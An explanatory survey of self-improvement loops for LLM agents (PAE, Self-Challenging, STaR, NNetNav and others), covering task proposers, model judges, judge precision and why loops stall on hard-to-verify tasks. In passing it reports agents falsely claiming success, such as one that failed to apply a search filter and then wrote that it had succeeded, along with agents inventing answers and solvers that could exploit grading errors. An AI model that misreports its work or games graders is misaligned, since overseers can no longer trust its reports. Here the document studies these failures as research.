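# Self-improvement loops for LLM agents, and why they stall on tasks that are hard to verify

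## What is a self-improvement loop, and what does it need?

A self-improvement loop is a cycle in which a large language model (LLM) produces the tasks, the attempts or the grades from which the same model learns. The usual alternative is for people to write the training tasks and check the answers, which is slow and expensive. Human feedback may also carry too little information to improve a model further once it gets close to human level in some domain, according to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026).

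Most of the research is very recent. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them posted in 2026. They concluded that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't.

### Agents and their scores

The learner is often an agent, which is a language model that acts over several steps, using tools or a website, to complete a task. Chen and colleagues count a model as an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when it only answers once. For example, a customer might tell a shop's agent that a kettle arrived in the wrong colour. The agent looks up the order in a database, asks which colour the customer wanted, and calls a function that exchanges the item. The full record of what the agent observed and did is called a trajectory. The reward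 is the trajectory's score, most often 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it usually arrives only at the end.

Older training of language models was simpler because the model gave one response to each prompt and received one score, as Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. An agent, by contrast, observes only part of its environment, and its actions change that environment. If an agent gets a single score of 0 after fifteen steps, the score doesn't show which step was the mistake.

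Researchers report success rates as pass@1, the share of tasks an agent completes on a single attempt (usually averaged over several tries), and pass@4, the share it completes at least once in four attempts. Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, measured both for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on a benchmark of simulated retail customer service. Before training, the model scored 8.9% at pass@1 and 15.7% at pass@4. The gap comes from tasks the model can do but not reliably, which are the most likely to yield both a success to copy and a failure to avoid.

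### One round of the loop

A round starts with the proposer, the role that invents tasks. In the shop, it reads the list of tools, perhaps queries the database for existing orders, and writes an instruction such as "exchange the blue kettle in this order for a red one". The solver then attempts the task, usually several times, because a language model picks its words partly at random, so its attempts will differ.

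Next, a grader decides whether each attempt succeeded. The grader may be a program checker, here a few lines of code that read the database afterwards and check that the order now lists a red kettle. It may also be a model judge, a language model that reads the trajectory and answers yes or no. The update then makes well-graded behaviour more likely, and the next round starts from the changed solver. One model can fill every role, but in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a web-agent system, the models that propose and grade stay fixed and only the solver learns.

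Zhou and colleagues point out that a model can often think up a sensible errand on a shopping site, and tell from the final screenshot whether the product is in the cart, even when it is bad at navigating the site to put it there. A self-improvement loop uses the easier skills to train the harder one. This gets difficult for hard-to-verify tasks, such as open-ended research or creative writing, where results can't be graded easily and reliably.

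### The true tasks and rewards are hidden

The same paper on web agents sets the problem out formally. Write $C$ for the distribution of tasks that real users will bring, $R$ for the true reward (whether the agent really did what the user wanted), and $\pi$ for the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The quantity that matters is the expected true reward on true tasks:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi(\cdot\mid c)}\big[R_c(\tau)\big]$$

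where $c$ is a task and $\tau$ a trajectory. Neither $C$ nor $R$ is available during training. Nobody can list in advance everything users will ask for, and the users are not there to say whether they are satisfied. So the loop trains on stand-ins: tasks from a proposer, $\hat C$, and grades from a grader, $\hat R$. It raises $\hat J$, the same expression with hats on $C$ and $R$, in the hope that $J$ will rise too. The difference between the two splits into parts:

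$$\hat J-J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat C}[\hat R-R]}_{\text{grading error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat C}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{C}[R]}_{\text{task mismatch}}$$

A perfect grader removes only the first part. An experiment in the *Self-Challenging* paper comes close to isolating the second. Zhou and colleagues trained an agent on self-made calculation tasks, and a program graded every attempt. With only 200 tasks, collecting more attempts per task raised success on those tasks but slightly lowered it on the benchmark's own test tasks. With 800 tasks, more attempts steadily raised the test score as well. The wider range of tasks helped even though the grading method stayed the same.

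Only $\hat J$ is available inside the loop, so estimating $J$ requires a held-out evaluation, a test that the agent neither writes nor sees during the loop. In practice, this is an existing benchmark, which itself only approximates what users want.

### How a grade changes the agent

The simplest update is to discard the failed trajectories, those with a grade of 0, and fine-tune the model to reproduce the actions in the rest. This is called rejection fine-tuning or filtered behaviour cloning.

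Reinforcement learning can also use the failures. In REINFORCE, one of the earliest algorithms of its family, $N$ attempts at a task move the model's parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat R_i-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau_i)$$

where the last factor is the direction that makes attempt $\tau_i$ more likely, and $b$ is a baseline, typically an estimate of the reward to expect on that task. An attempt that beats the baseline becomes more likely and one that falls short becomes less likely. Set $b$ to zero, with rewards of 0 or 1, and the failures drop out of the sum, which leaves fine-tuning on successes.

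The formula also shows why task difficulty matters. Suppose the baseline is the average reward of the $N$ attempts. If they all fail or all succeed, every bracket is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, however accurate the grades are.

Using more of the signal can improve results. On the calculation tasks, Zhou and colleagues raised pass@1 from 20.3% to 31.8% by fine-tuning on successes, and to 43.2% with online reinforcement learning, which collects fresh attempts as the model changes. But the online methods were also more sensitive to their settings, and one of them, GRPO, dropped to 0% at the end of training without careful tuning.

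An agent can also improve without any change to its model's parameters. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the model's parameters plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around them. A loop can rewrite only the scaffold, which is typically faster and easier to reverse than changing the parameters. An early example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. As Liu and van der Schaar (2025) describe in *Position*, it stores each new skill as executable code in a library and reuses it later.

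### Distillation is a different thing

In distillation, a weaker model learns to imitate a stronger model's attempts. Researchers differ on where to draw the line between this and self-improvement. Yang and colleagues count a loop as self-improvement even if it uses teacher models and outside verifiers, as long as it runs without people. The *Self-Challenging* paper is stricter and reports self-improvement and distillation as separate settings. Llama-3.1-8B writes the tasks in both, but in the distillation setting the much larger Llama-3.1-70B attempts them.

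The stricter usage is more informative here because the two settings depend on the grader so differently. In the distillation runs, the student trained on all of the teacher's trajectories, including failures, so the grades did not affect what it learned. A good distillation result is therefore no evidence that a model can improve using its own grades.

### Where the parts came from

Automatic task-setting is older than LLM agents. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions of one agent, Alice and Bob, that take turns in the same environment. Alice sets a task by carrying it out, and Bob must then undo what Alice did or, after a reset, repeat it. If they take times $t_A$ and $t_B$, Bob's reward is $-\gamma t_B$ and Alice's is $\gamma\max(0,\,t_B-t_A)$, where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. Alice earns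 more when Bob is slow and less when Alice itself is slow, so its best move is to set the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do.

Those experiments used gridworlds, simulated control problems and the game StarCraft. *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied the scheme to a simulated robot arm and tested it on held-out tasks such as stacking blocks and setting a table. Every goal in that system is achievable, because Alice has just reached it, and a program can measure whether the objects are in place. When a language model writes a task, the task may be impossible, or a program may be unable to check the result.

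In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, a 6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

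Even with correct answers to grade against, this loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because a problem it never solves yields no training example. The paper's remedy was to show the model the correct answer, ask for reasoning that leads to it, and then train on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. This requires someone to know the answer, and often nobody does when a model has made up the task.

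*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) automated the writing of tasks. It started from 175 human-written tasks and prompted GPT-3 with eight examples at a time until the model had produced about 52,000 instructions, with inputs and answers. Simple rules removed near-duplicates and malformed items, but nothing checked whether an answer was right. When one of the researchers reviewed 200 examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% of the examples were valid in every part.

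Training on this material still raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on a benchmark of unseen language tasks, which measures overlap with reference answers. The untrained model had produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should have, so it could still learn something from a half-wrong example in the right format. It is much less clear whether errors stay this harmless once a model has learned the format and has to get the answers right.

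Next, models began to grade their own responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a Llama 2 model write four responses to each prompt and score them from 0 to 5, then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest. In the main experiments, the prompts came from a separate, fixed model. Over successive versions, the trained model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a test of instruction-following rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44%. GPT-4 judged that test, so the measure of improvement also relied on a model's opinion. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, and Yuan and colleagues expected the effect to saturate.

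### Wrong grades and bad tasks

A false positive is a failed attempt that the grader marks as a success. Suppose a customer asks the shop assistant agent to exchange an item, but the agent refunds it instead, and the grader checks only that the order's status has changed. The attempt scores 1, and fine-tuning on successes then teaches the agent to repeat the mistake.

A false negative is an attempt graded as a failure although the agent did nothing wrong. In one example from the *Self-Challenging* paper, the agent is told to return an order that does not exist, so nothing it did could have earned a 1. A more careful grader would not help, since the grade is accurate in the sense that no return took place. The fault lies in the task, even though it is recorded as the agent's failure.

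Task quality therefore needs its own definition. A good task meets four conditions. First, the agent can complete it, which rules out the task with the missing order. Second, it is fully specified. "Help me return one of my latest orders" is not, because one agent may pick a reasonable order that the checker does not expect, while another picks the expected order by luck. Third, the available grader can grade it correctly, which rules out the exchange with the careless checker. Fourth, it is neither trivial nor out of reach, for the reason shown by the REINFORCE formula. A loop can meet the fourth condition and fail the others, because impossible and ambiguous tasks have low success rates, much like hard ones.

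### What counts as a stall

A loop can stall in three ways. The first is that scores level off, as in STaR when the model solves no new problems. The model may still have more to learn at that point. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), which describes an automated training loop, allows for the possibility that the measurement has stopped being informative, and its loop switches to a different evaluation when progress flattens.

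Scores may also rise and then fall. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) lists several methods whose gains stall or reverse over many rounds of training. In one case of reinforcement learning on code, stopping early recovered part of the lost accuracy.

In the remaining kind of stall, which is the hardest to notice, the agent's own score $\hat J$ keeps rising while its true performance $J$ stays flat or drops. The run on 200 calculation tasks was a mild case. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) traces a related pattern through a growing body of work, in which the target score keeps rising while the model gets worse at other things, such as giving varied answers or solving unfamiliar problems. A held-out evaluation that covers only the target skill would miss that damage too.

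## Do agents that set and grade their own tasks get better at basic web work?

They do, at least when the model starts out weak and the tasks are short. The main example is PAE, the web-agent system in which the proposer and judge stay fixed while the solver learns. Using model-generated tasks and grades, Zhou and colleagues raised one agent's success rate on live websites from 22.2% to 33.0%. The best open model in their comparison scored 22.6%.

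Those scores are from December 2024 and are now out of date. GPT-4 once solved about 14% of all tasks in the WebArena benchmark. The agent in *GEPA-Curator* (2026) scored 79.2% on WebArena's GitLab tasks before any optimisation. Researchers still use much the same method to train web agents.

### How PAE works

In the main runs, the proposer was Claude 3 Sonnet, which received a website's name, an example task and some rules. Each task had to take three to seven steps, work without signing in, and be gradable from the last three screenshots and the agent's answer. A name is enough for a site like Amazon, which the model knows from its training data. For less familiar sites, Zhou and colleagues also tried adding screenshots from their own use of the site. The proposer wrote all its tasks before training began (100,000 for the live websites), so the tasks did not adapt to the solver's progress.

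The solver was LLaVa-1.6, an open model that takes images and text as input, with either 7 or 34 billion parameters. At each step it received a screenshot with a number on every link, button and text box. It wrote some brief reasoning, then chose an action, such as clicking element 12. An attempt ended when the solver gave an answer or reached ten steps.

The judge, again Claude 3 Sonnet, looked at the task, the answer and the last three screenshots, and returned 1 or 0. Its prompt included a warning that the agent was likely to make up answers, and an instruction to fail any claim that the screenshots did not support. The solver then learned to imitate the thoughts and actions in the attempts that scored 1, and the next round began. On the live websites, each round collected 4,096 attempts.

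The loop could not start from the original LLaVa models, which scored below 1% on the live websites and so produced almost no successes to imitate. Zhou and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned them on 11,220 trajectories that Claude 3 Sonnet had produced on 85 other websites, although three quarters of those trajectories were failures. This distillation raised the smaller model's score from 0% to 14.9%, about twice as many percentage points as the loop added afterwards.

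### What the loop added

Zhou and colleagues tested the agents on two sets of tasks that people had written. WebVoyager has tasks on live sites such as GitHub and Allrecipes, and the team used the 557 that were still possible. WebArena runs on private copies of websites, where programs can check the outcome. The team also had Claude write 500 test tasks for websites that the solver had not visited during the loop. The table gives success rates in percent.

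| Agent | WebVoyager | WebArena Easy | Sites not in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVa-7B after warm-up | 14.9 | 18.0 | 9.1 |
| LLaVa-7B, PAE with Claude 3 Sonnet | 22.3 | 24.6 | 16.3 |
| LLaVa-7B, PAE with Qwen2VL-7B | 21.7 | 23.1 | 13.7 |
| LLaVa-34B after warm-up | 22.2 | – | 16.1 |
| LLaVa-34B, PAE with Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.0 | – | 21.4 |
| Qwen2VL-7B as the agent | 1.4 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2VL-72B as the agent | 22.6 | 23.9 | 8.3 |
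| Claude 3 Sonnet as the agent | 42.4 | 36.0 | 25.0 |

When Claude 3 Sonnet sets the tasks and grades the attempts, every relative gain over the warm-up is more than 30%, though the results in each column need a caveat.

Claude 3 Sonnet graded both the training attempts and the WebVoyager test, so a solver that had only learned to exploit its grading mistakes would also have scored well. To check for this, people graded 200 attempts per method. They disagreed with the model on 8.6% of individual attempts, but the overall success rates differed by only 1.7% on average. Scores also rose on WebArena, which is graded by programs, so the improvement looks real.

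On WebArena's original forum and shop tasks, the warmed-up 7B model scored 1.4% and 5.8%, and about half of those successes were lucky guesses that a task was impossible. That left too few real successes to learn from, so for WebArena Easy, Zhou and colleagues wrote 50 easier tasks for each site, such as "Browse the Patio and Garden shopping category". They kept the map tasks unchanged, and the loop raised success on those from 15.2% to 19.5%.

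The 85 sites in the last column also supplied the warm-up trajectories. The model had the same exposure to them before and after the loop, so the rise from 9.1% to 16.3% is good evidence that the practice transferred. It doesn't show how the agent would do on a website it never saw in training.

### Why it worked

Zhou and colleagues credit the gap that the loop was designed to use: models are better at proposing and judging web tasks than at doing them. The best evidence for this is the run with Qwen2VL-7B. As an agent it completed 1.4% of the WebVoyager tasks, so it had almost no browsing skill to pass on. Yet when it proposed the tasks and judged the attempts, LLaVa-7B improved from 14.9% to 21.7%, nearly as much as with Claude. The skill must have come mostly from the solver's own successful attempts. (Oddly, the same paper lists among its limitations that open models hallucinate too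 much to be reliable judges.)

The loop seems to have reduced each solver's main type of error. The 7B model's was answering with invented information, and the rate of these errors fell from 37% to 23%. The 34B model more often had a sensible plan but clicked the wrong thing, and the rate of those errors fell from 45% to 21%. One test task was to find a page about GitHub's Advanced Security product, which had no direct link from the page the agent had reached. The warmed-up model browsed the site aimlessly, while the PAE-trained model searched for the page on Google.

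Giving the judge an easy question also mattered. When Zhou and colleagues asked Claude to grade every step instead of the outcome, it graded too generously, and the solver ended up worse than before the loop. They also had Claude write a small checking program for each task. The success criteria in these programs often required things that did not exist, such as a made-up web address, which made most tasks impossible to pass.

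A further experiment removed the solver's written thoughts. The solver still improved on the proposed tasks but did much worse on the human-written ones, so someone looking only at the training score could have missed how little of the improvement carried over.

### How accurate are the judges?

PAE built on earlier work that tested whether models could grade digital agents. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V the instruction, the agent's actions and usually only the final screenshot. Its verdicts matched WebArena's tests 80.6% of the time and human verdicts on Android phone tasks 90.6% of the time.

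They then trained agents on human-written phone tasks, using a judge that rated single steps. Because people supplied the tasks, these experiments isolate the effect of the grades. On Android, the agent initially completed 15 of 96 test tasks. Imitating all of its own attempts raised this to 18.9 on average, and imitating only the steps that the judge approved raised it to 26.0. In a smaller iPhone experiment, the same two methods raised the agent's successes from 8 out of 52 to 11 and 14, respectively. Step-by-step grading worked here but failed in PAE, so its value probably depends on the judge and the tasks.

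The same paper used judges to decide when an agent should retry a task, which raised a GPT-4 agent's success rate on WebArena by up to a relative 29%. False negatives did more harm than false positives here, because an agent that had to repeat a successful attempt nearly always failed the second time. When an agent learns by imitation, false positives are the bigger worry because the agent copies failed attempts that were judged successful.

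The relevant measure for imitation is therefore precision, the share of attempts marked successful that really succeeded. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) measured it in *AgentRewardBench* by having experts label 1,302 trajectories from four models on five benchmarks. Of the 12 model judges they tested, GPT-4o had the highest precision, 69.8%, and recognised 83.1% of the real successes. An agent that imitated the attempts GPT-4o approved would be copying failures about three times in ten. A version of Pan and colleagues' judge that used GPT-4o had a precision of 67.7%.

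This looks much worse than 80% or 90% agreement, but the two kinds of figure are compatible. Let $p$ be the agent's true success rate, $r$ the share of successes that the judge passes, and $f$ the share of failures that it passes by mistake. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}$$

Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of successes and 90% of failures, so $r=0.9$ and $f=0.1$. Precision is 90% if the agent succeeds on half its attempts, but only 50% if it succeeds on one in ten. Harder tasks therefore produce worse training data even when they are no harder to judge.

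In practice, they are often harder to judge. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart but didn't buy it, and the judge reported a purchase. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, which the judge believed. PAE's judge saw the solver's final answer but none of its earlier thoughts, so it had fewer misleading claims to go on.

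The programs that grade benchmarks make the opposite mistake of rejecting successful work. Lù and colleagues found that these programs recognised only 55.9% of the real successes. One program rejected "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park" because it accepted only the park's name. On a sample of WebArena tasks, the experts found that a GPT-4o agent completed 42.3%, compared with 25.6% according to the programs and 50.0% according to a GPT-4o judge. This is also a problem for held-out evaluations, because an agent could gain points just by learning to give shorter answers.

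### A loop that stopped after one round

An early experiment on WebArena shows how false positives can affect an agent over successive rounds. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve at Web Agent Tasks*, Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024) had Qwen-1.5-72B attempt all 812 tasks in the benchmark. Instead of using a separate judge, they discarded every attempt in which the model reported failure, declined to answer or caused an error. Of the 58 attempts left, 43% were correct, compared with 7% of all attempts.

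Fine-tuning on these 58 raised the model's score from 7.14% to 8.87%. Adding tasks that the model had invented raised it to 9.36%, which means the model solved 18 more tasks than before fine-tuning. The model had also made up the web pages and correct actions for the invented tasks. Training on these invented examples alone lowered the score to 6.16%, which suggests that imagined websites are a poor substitute for real ones. All of these scores are low, given that an agent that always answers "N/A" gets 4.68%.

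A second round of training on the model's own attempts didn't help. The filter kept 33 correct attempts, up from 25, but also 98 failed ones, up from 33, so only 25% of the attempts it kept were correct. The model then scored 8.37%, four tasks fewer than after the first round, which is better described as levelling off than as a decline. The data probably got worse because the filter relied on the model reporting its own failures, and the first round had trained it on attempts without such reports.

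### Finding better tasks

Accurate grades don't help with a task that can't be done. When PAE's proposer was given only the name of the map site, OpenStreetMap, it generated tasks such as finding the current showtimes at a cinema, which the site doesn't have. Also giving it screenshots raised the solver's score on the map tasks from 19.5% to 21.7%. The screenshots made almost no difference on the forum and the shop, where the test tasks were simpler.

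Murty, Zhu and colleagues point out in *NNetNav* (2024) that proposers like this also miss many good tasks. A model that has seen only the front page of a code-hosting site can't propose a task about Eric Bailey's contributions to a project, because it has not seen his name.

Their solution is to act first and name the task afterwards. A model explores a website while playing a plausible user, and after every four actions it is prompted to describe what has changed and write an instruction that those actions would have fulfilled. A model judge then checks whether the instruction matches the actions. If it does, the pair becomes a training example and the exploration continues. If it doesn't, the episode ends, on the assumption that a sensible long task is made up of sensible shorter ones. As long as the description is right, the task is possible because the agent has just done it, as with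 Alice's goals in asymmetric self-play.

That condition matters because the judge from *NNetNav* had a precision of only 52.5% in Lù and colleagues' tests. Even so, the approach did better than proposing tasks first when Murty and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on equal numbers of examples from each method, filtered by the same judge. The model's WebArena score rose from 1.0% to 4.2% with task-first examples and to 7.2% with action-first examples. An earlier system, *BAGEL* (2024), also labelled attempts after the fact, but Murty and colleagues say it scaled poorly to real websites because it had no effective way to explore them.

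The best *NNetNav* agent reached 16.3% on WebArena, but it learned from examples generated by the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. When the 8B model learned from 302 examples of its own, its score rose from 1.0% to 5.3%. The whole gain came from the shopping and map sites, and the model still completed no tasks on the other three sites.

Tasks also need to be the right difficulty, and a fixed list like PAE's becomes too easy as the solver improves. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead generates new tasks from the ones the solver has failed, and a model trained to recognise success grades the attempts. Variations on a recent failure are a reasonable guess at tasks just beyond the solver's ability. In a later comparison on a smaller version of WebArena, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a 38.8% success rate for the released 8B *WebRL* model.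 The same base model scored 20.6% after plain imitation and 30.3% with DigiRL, another reinforcement learning method. These methods differ in several ways, so the new tasks may not explain all of the improvement.

Building on failures has its own risk, because a solver can also fail when the task is impossible or the judge is wrong. *GEPA-Curator*, which improves an agent's prompt instead of its parameters, had this problem on WebArena's GitLab tasks. A judge that gives inconsistent verdicts makes a task look difficult but learnable. Choosing tasks by counting successes and failures led to a score of 81.8%, compared with 84.2% when a model read the attempts and the judge's evidence before choosing. The difference is small relative to the variation between runs, but in the expected direction.

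### Where self-trained web agents stand now

Researchers still use much of PAE's recipe with newer models. The update in *WebGym* (2026), which amounts to imitating successful attempts, raised an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B from 26.2% to 42.9% on held-out tasks. The warm-up is also still in use. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) stress its importance for reinforcement learning, and *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes starting from a stronger model's trajectories because small models know too little about browsing. So most of these agents first need another model's help to reach the point where they can improve through practice.

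Model judges are still common, since many web tasks have no single correct answer that a program could check for. In *Weblica* (2026), GPT-4o supplies the training reward, and its verdicts match people's 88% of the time. Two of Lù and colleagues' experts agreed with each other about as often (89.3%), although the two figures come from different tasks. The 88% also includes agreement on failed attempts, so precision could be considerably lower on tasks where the agent usually fails.

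Agents can avoid the model judge by practising on cloned websites, where a program checks each generated task against the site's database (*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, 2026). This removes the judge's errors but limits practice to sites that someone can clone. Ren and colleagues also warn that web agents can overfit to particular sites, and the *NNetNav* results support that warning. Agents trained on live sites scored 35.2% on WebVoyager but only 9.5% on WebArena, while those trained on WebArena's sites scored 28.1% on WebVoyager and 16.3% on WebArena.

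Agents still tend to stop improving. Fang, Zhang and colleagues write in *WebEvolver* that self-improvement on the web "often stagnates", which they attribute partly to agents exploring too little. They add a second model that learns to predict the next page and can then act as a simulated website for extra practice. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), most agents that stored lessons in memory instead of changing their parameters finished at or below their starting score on new web tasks.

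### What counts as basic

The tasks that produced PAE's gains were basic in two ways. The goal was visible from the start page, so a model could propose it after seeing little more than the site's name. The final screen showed whether the agent had succeeded, so a judge could grade the attempt without knowing what else had happened. Zhou and colleagues built both properties into the proposer's instructions and rewrote the WebArena tasks that were still too hard.

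Judges do much worse without the second property. Lù and colleagues measured a precision of 94.6% for the GPT-4o judge on WorkArena, a set of simple tasks in office software, but only 63.0% on WorkArena++, where tasks combine several steps. Part of that drop may come from agents failing more often, as the precision formula predicts. But judges were also poor at identifying unwanted side effects, such as an extra purchase, which the last page may not show. When a GPT-4o mini judge reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time.

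Both properties are harder to get in tool-use tasks like the shop assistant's, on which the *Self-Challenging* paper later tested PAE. In these tasks, whether a customer's request is possible can depend on a database record that the proposer has never seen.

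## What happens when the proposed tasks are not checked?

Zhou and colleagues reported in the June 2025 *Self-Challenging* paper, which has the same lead author as PAE, that PAE's method produced almost no improvement on tool-use tasks. In their view, having a model propose tasks and judge attempts works well enough for fairly basic tasks, but it includes no "explicit mechanisms to improve task quality" or to ensure that the results can be verified. In their alternative, the proposer tries out the tools first and attaches runnable tests to each task.

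### PAE on tool-use tasks

Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in four environments. In Calculation, the agent combines small functions, for example to decode a message that was encoded in three steps. The tool documentation contains nearly everything it needs. In Web Browsing, the agent follows links through made-up text pages to find a fact. In Retail and Airline, it talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. In the last three environments, the agent can't see most of the relevant information until it looks for it.

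In the PAE runs, the 8B model proposed tasks after reading only the tool documentation or the first web page, then judged the attempts by reading the trajectories. Each method used 800 tasks and 12,000 attempts. The table gives pass@1 in percent, averaged over four attempts per test task.

| Model and training | Calculation | Web Browsing | Retail | Airline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 20.3 | 16.2 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 12.0 |
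| 8B, PAE, own attempts | 27.6 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
| 8B, Self-Challenging, own attempts | 31.8 | 44.9 | 13.0 | 4.2 | 23.5 |
| 8B, PAE, 70B teacher | 44.3 | 45.6 | 23.7 | 6.7 | 30.1 |
| 8B, Self-Challenging, 70B teacher | 43.2 | 50.0 | 28.9 | 6.7 | 32.2 |
| 70B, untrained | 57.3 | 64.0 | 34.6 | 9.2 | 41.3 |

When the 8B model learned from its own attempts, PAE raised the average by less than one point, while the new method nearly doubled it. PAE's one clear gain was in Calculation, where the proposer could see almost everything that mattered. Its scores fell in Web Browsing and Airline, but not by much. Going by the reported percentages, these tests had about 34 and 30 tasks, so at four attempts per task each fall amounts to three successes. It is safer to conclude that PAE did nothing there than that it did harm. (The new method's gain in Airline is just as thin, from three successes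 to five.)

For example, in one of PAE's Retail tasks, the customer asks the agent to look up any pending orders, return some items from those that have been delivered, exchange the remaining items, and cancel whatever is still pending. The request doesn't name any orders or items, and it contradicts itself because a pending order has not been delivered. Nobody could say what the database should look like afterwards, so no judge could grade the attempt properly.

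### Why a strong teacher hides bad tasks

The two methods nearly tie when Llama-3.1-70B makes the attempts and the 8B model copies them. One reason is that the student copies every attempt, so wrong grades do no harm. The other is probably that a capable agent does things worth copying even when the request is vague, such as looking up the customer, asking which order they mean, and calling the functions with correctly formatted arguments. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the successful attempts, the Self-Challenging student's average dropped from 32.2% to 27.8%, so the failed attempts were useful too.

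When an agent learns from its own successes, an impossible task gives it nothing to learn from if the grader correctly fails the attempt, and a bad example if the grader passes it by mistake.

Task quality still made some difference to distillation. In Retail, the student scored 5.2 points higher with the new tasks than with PAE's. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the teacher being more likely to search the database when given a precise request than a vague one. In Calculation, where there is nothing to search for, PAE's tasks were slightly better.

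### Code-as-Task

In the new method, the proposer explores first. In one Retail example, it looks up a customer's details, opens their order and finds out which versions of the product the shop sells before writing anything.

The proposer then writes a task in a format called Code-as-Task. Each task has an instruction, a checking function, an example solution and three failure cases, which are near misses that the function should reject. Everything except the instruction is code, so a computer can test the checking function on the example solution and the failure cases. If this test fails, the proposer receives the error message and can revise the task.

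Take a customer who wants to exchange a steel water bottle in their latest order for a glass one and settle the difference through PayPal. The task has to get through three filters:

1. The checking function must run. This removes code with errors in it, but a function that refers to a non-existent order can survive. Of the 8B model's proposals, 47.7% passed.
2. The example solution must satisfy the checking function. If the proposer has made up the order number, the exchange cannot go through, and the task is out. With this requirement, 9.5% passed.
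3. None of the failure cases may satisfy it. One of them might exchange the wrong item, and another might charge the wrong account. With all the filters in place, 5.2% passed.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate a bad checker with a task that involves exchanging a water bottle. The checker tests only whether the order's status has changed to "item modified", so it passes the example solution but would also pass an exchange of any other item. A failure case that exchanges the wrong item exposes this fault. A sound checker would also compare the item removed, the item added and the payment method.

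About 5.2% of the proposed tasks pass, so the proposer writes about nineteen for each one that passes. In Retail, generating the tasks took 32 hours on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 24 hours for the attempts and 3 for the fine-tuning. The tests stay fixed during training, unlike in loops where the agent rewrites its own tests.

### How one filter made the grades worse

To find out what each part contributed, one of the researchers labelled 50 of the 8B model's Retail attempts for each of four versions of the method. PAE's tasks led to many false negatives, mostly because the tasks were ambiguous or impossible. Adding exploration and a checking function helped only slightly. Adding the example solution removed many impossible tasks and so reduced false negatives considerably, but it also increased false positives.

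This side effect comes from selection. A strict checking function accepts the example solution only if it is right, and a weak model often gets it wrong. A lax function accepts nearly anything, in some cases even an attempt that does nothing. So the filter discards many tasks with good checkers and keeps nearly all of those with bad ones. The solution requirement cut the number of tasks that passed to about a fifth. If one in twenty tasks had a checker that accepted everything, all of those tasks would survive and make up about a quarter of the remaining set.

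The failure cases reveal a checker that accepts everything, because such a checker accepts them too. With all three filters, the researcher found no false positives in the 50 attempts. That is encouraging, but with a sample this small, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% of attempts, which would be a serious problem for an agent that completes only 8.9% of the Retail test tasks.

### The instruction stays untested

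Many false negatives remained even with the full set of filters, mainly because the tasks lacked necessary information. In one of these tasks, the customer asks to return a smart thermostat through a particular PayPal account, but the instruction contains no name, email address or order number, so the agent cannot find the customer's account.

The filters miss this omission because none of them tests the instruction. The proposer looked up the order before writing the solution and the checker, then put the order number directly into both, so the two agree. Zhou and colleagues left the problem open because detecting it requires understanding what the instruction leaves out.

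Even a stronger agent would fail tasks that depend on information it doesn't have. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built fifteen tasks that depend on private conventions, such as dividing by a baseline of 235 instead of the more obvious 240. With identical instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 68.0% of its attempts when it had a short document listing the conventions and none when it didn't. In a training loop, all of the failures without the document would look like a lack of skill.

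Filtering also made the 8B model's tasks less varied, as measured by the length of the example solution, while the 70B model's tasks stayed about as varied as before. This limits self-improvement, because a weak proposer can only certify tasks that it can already solve in code.

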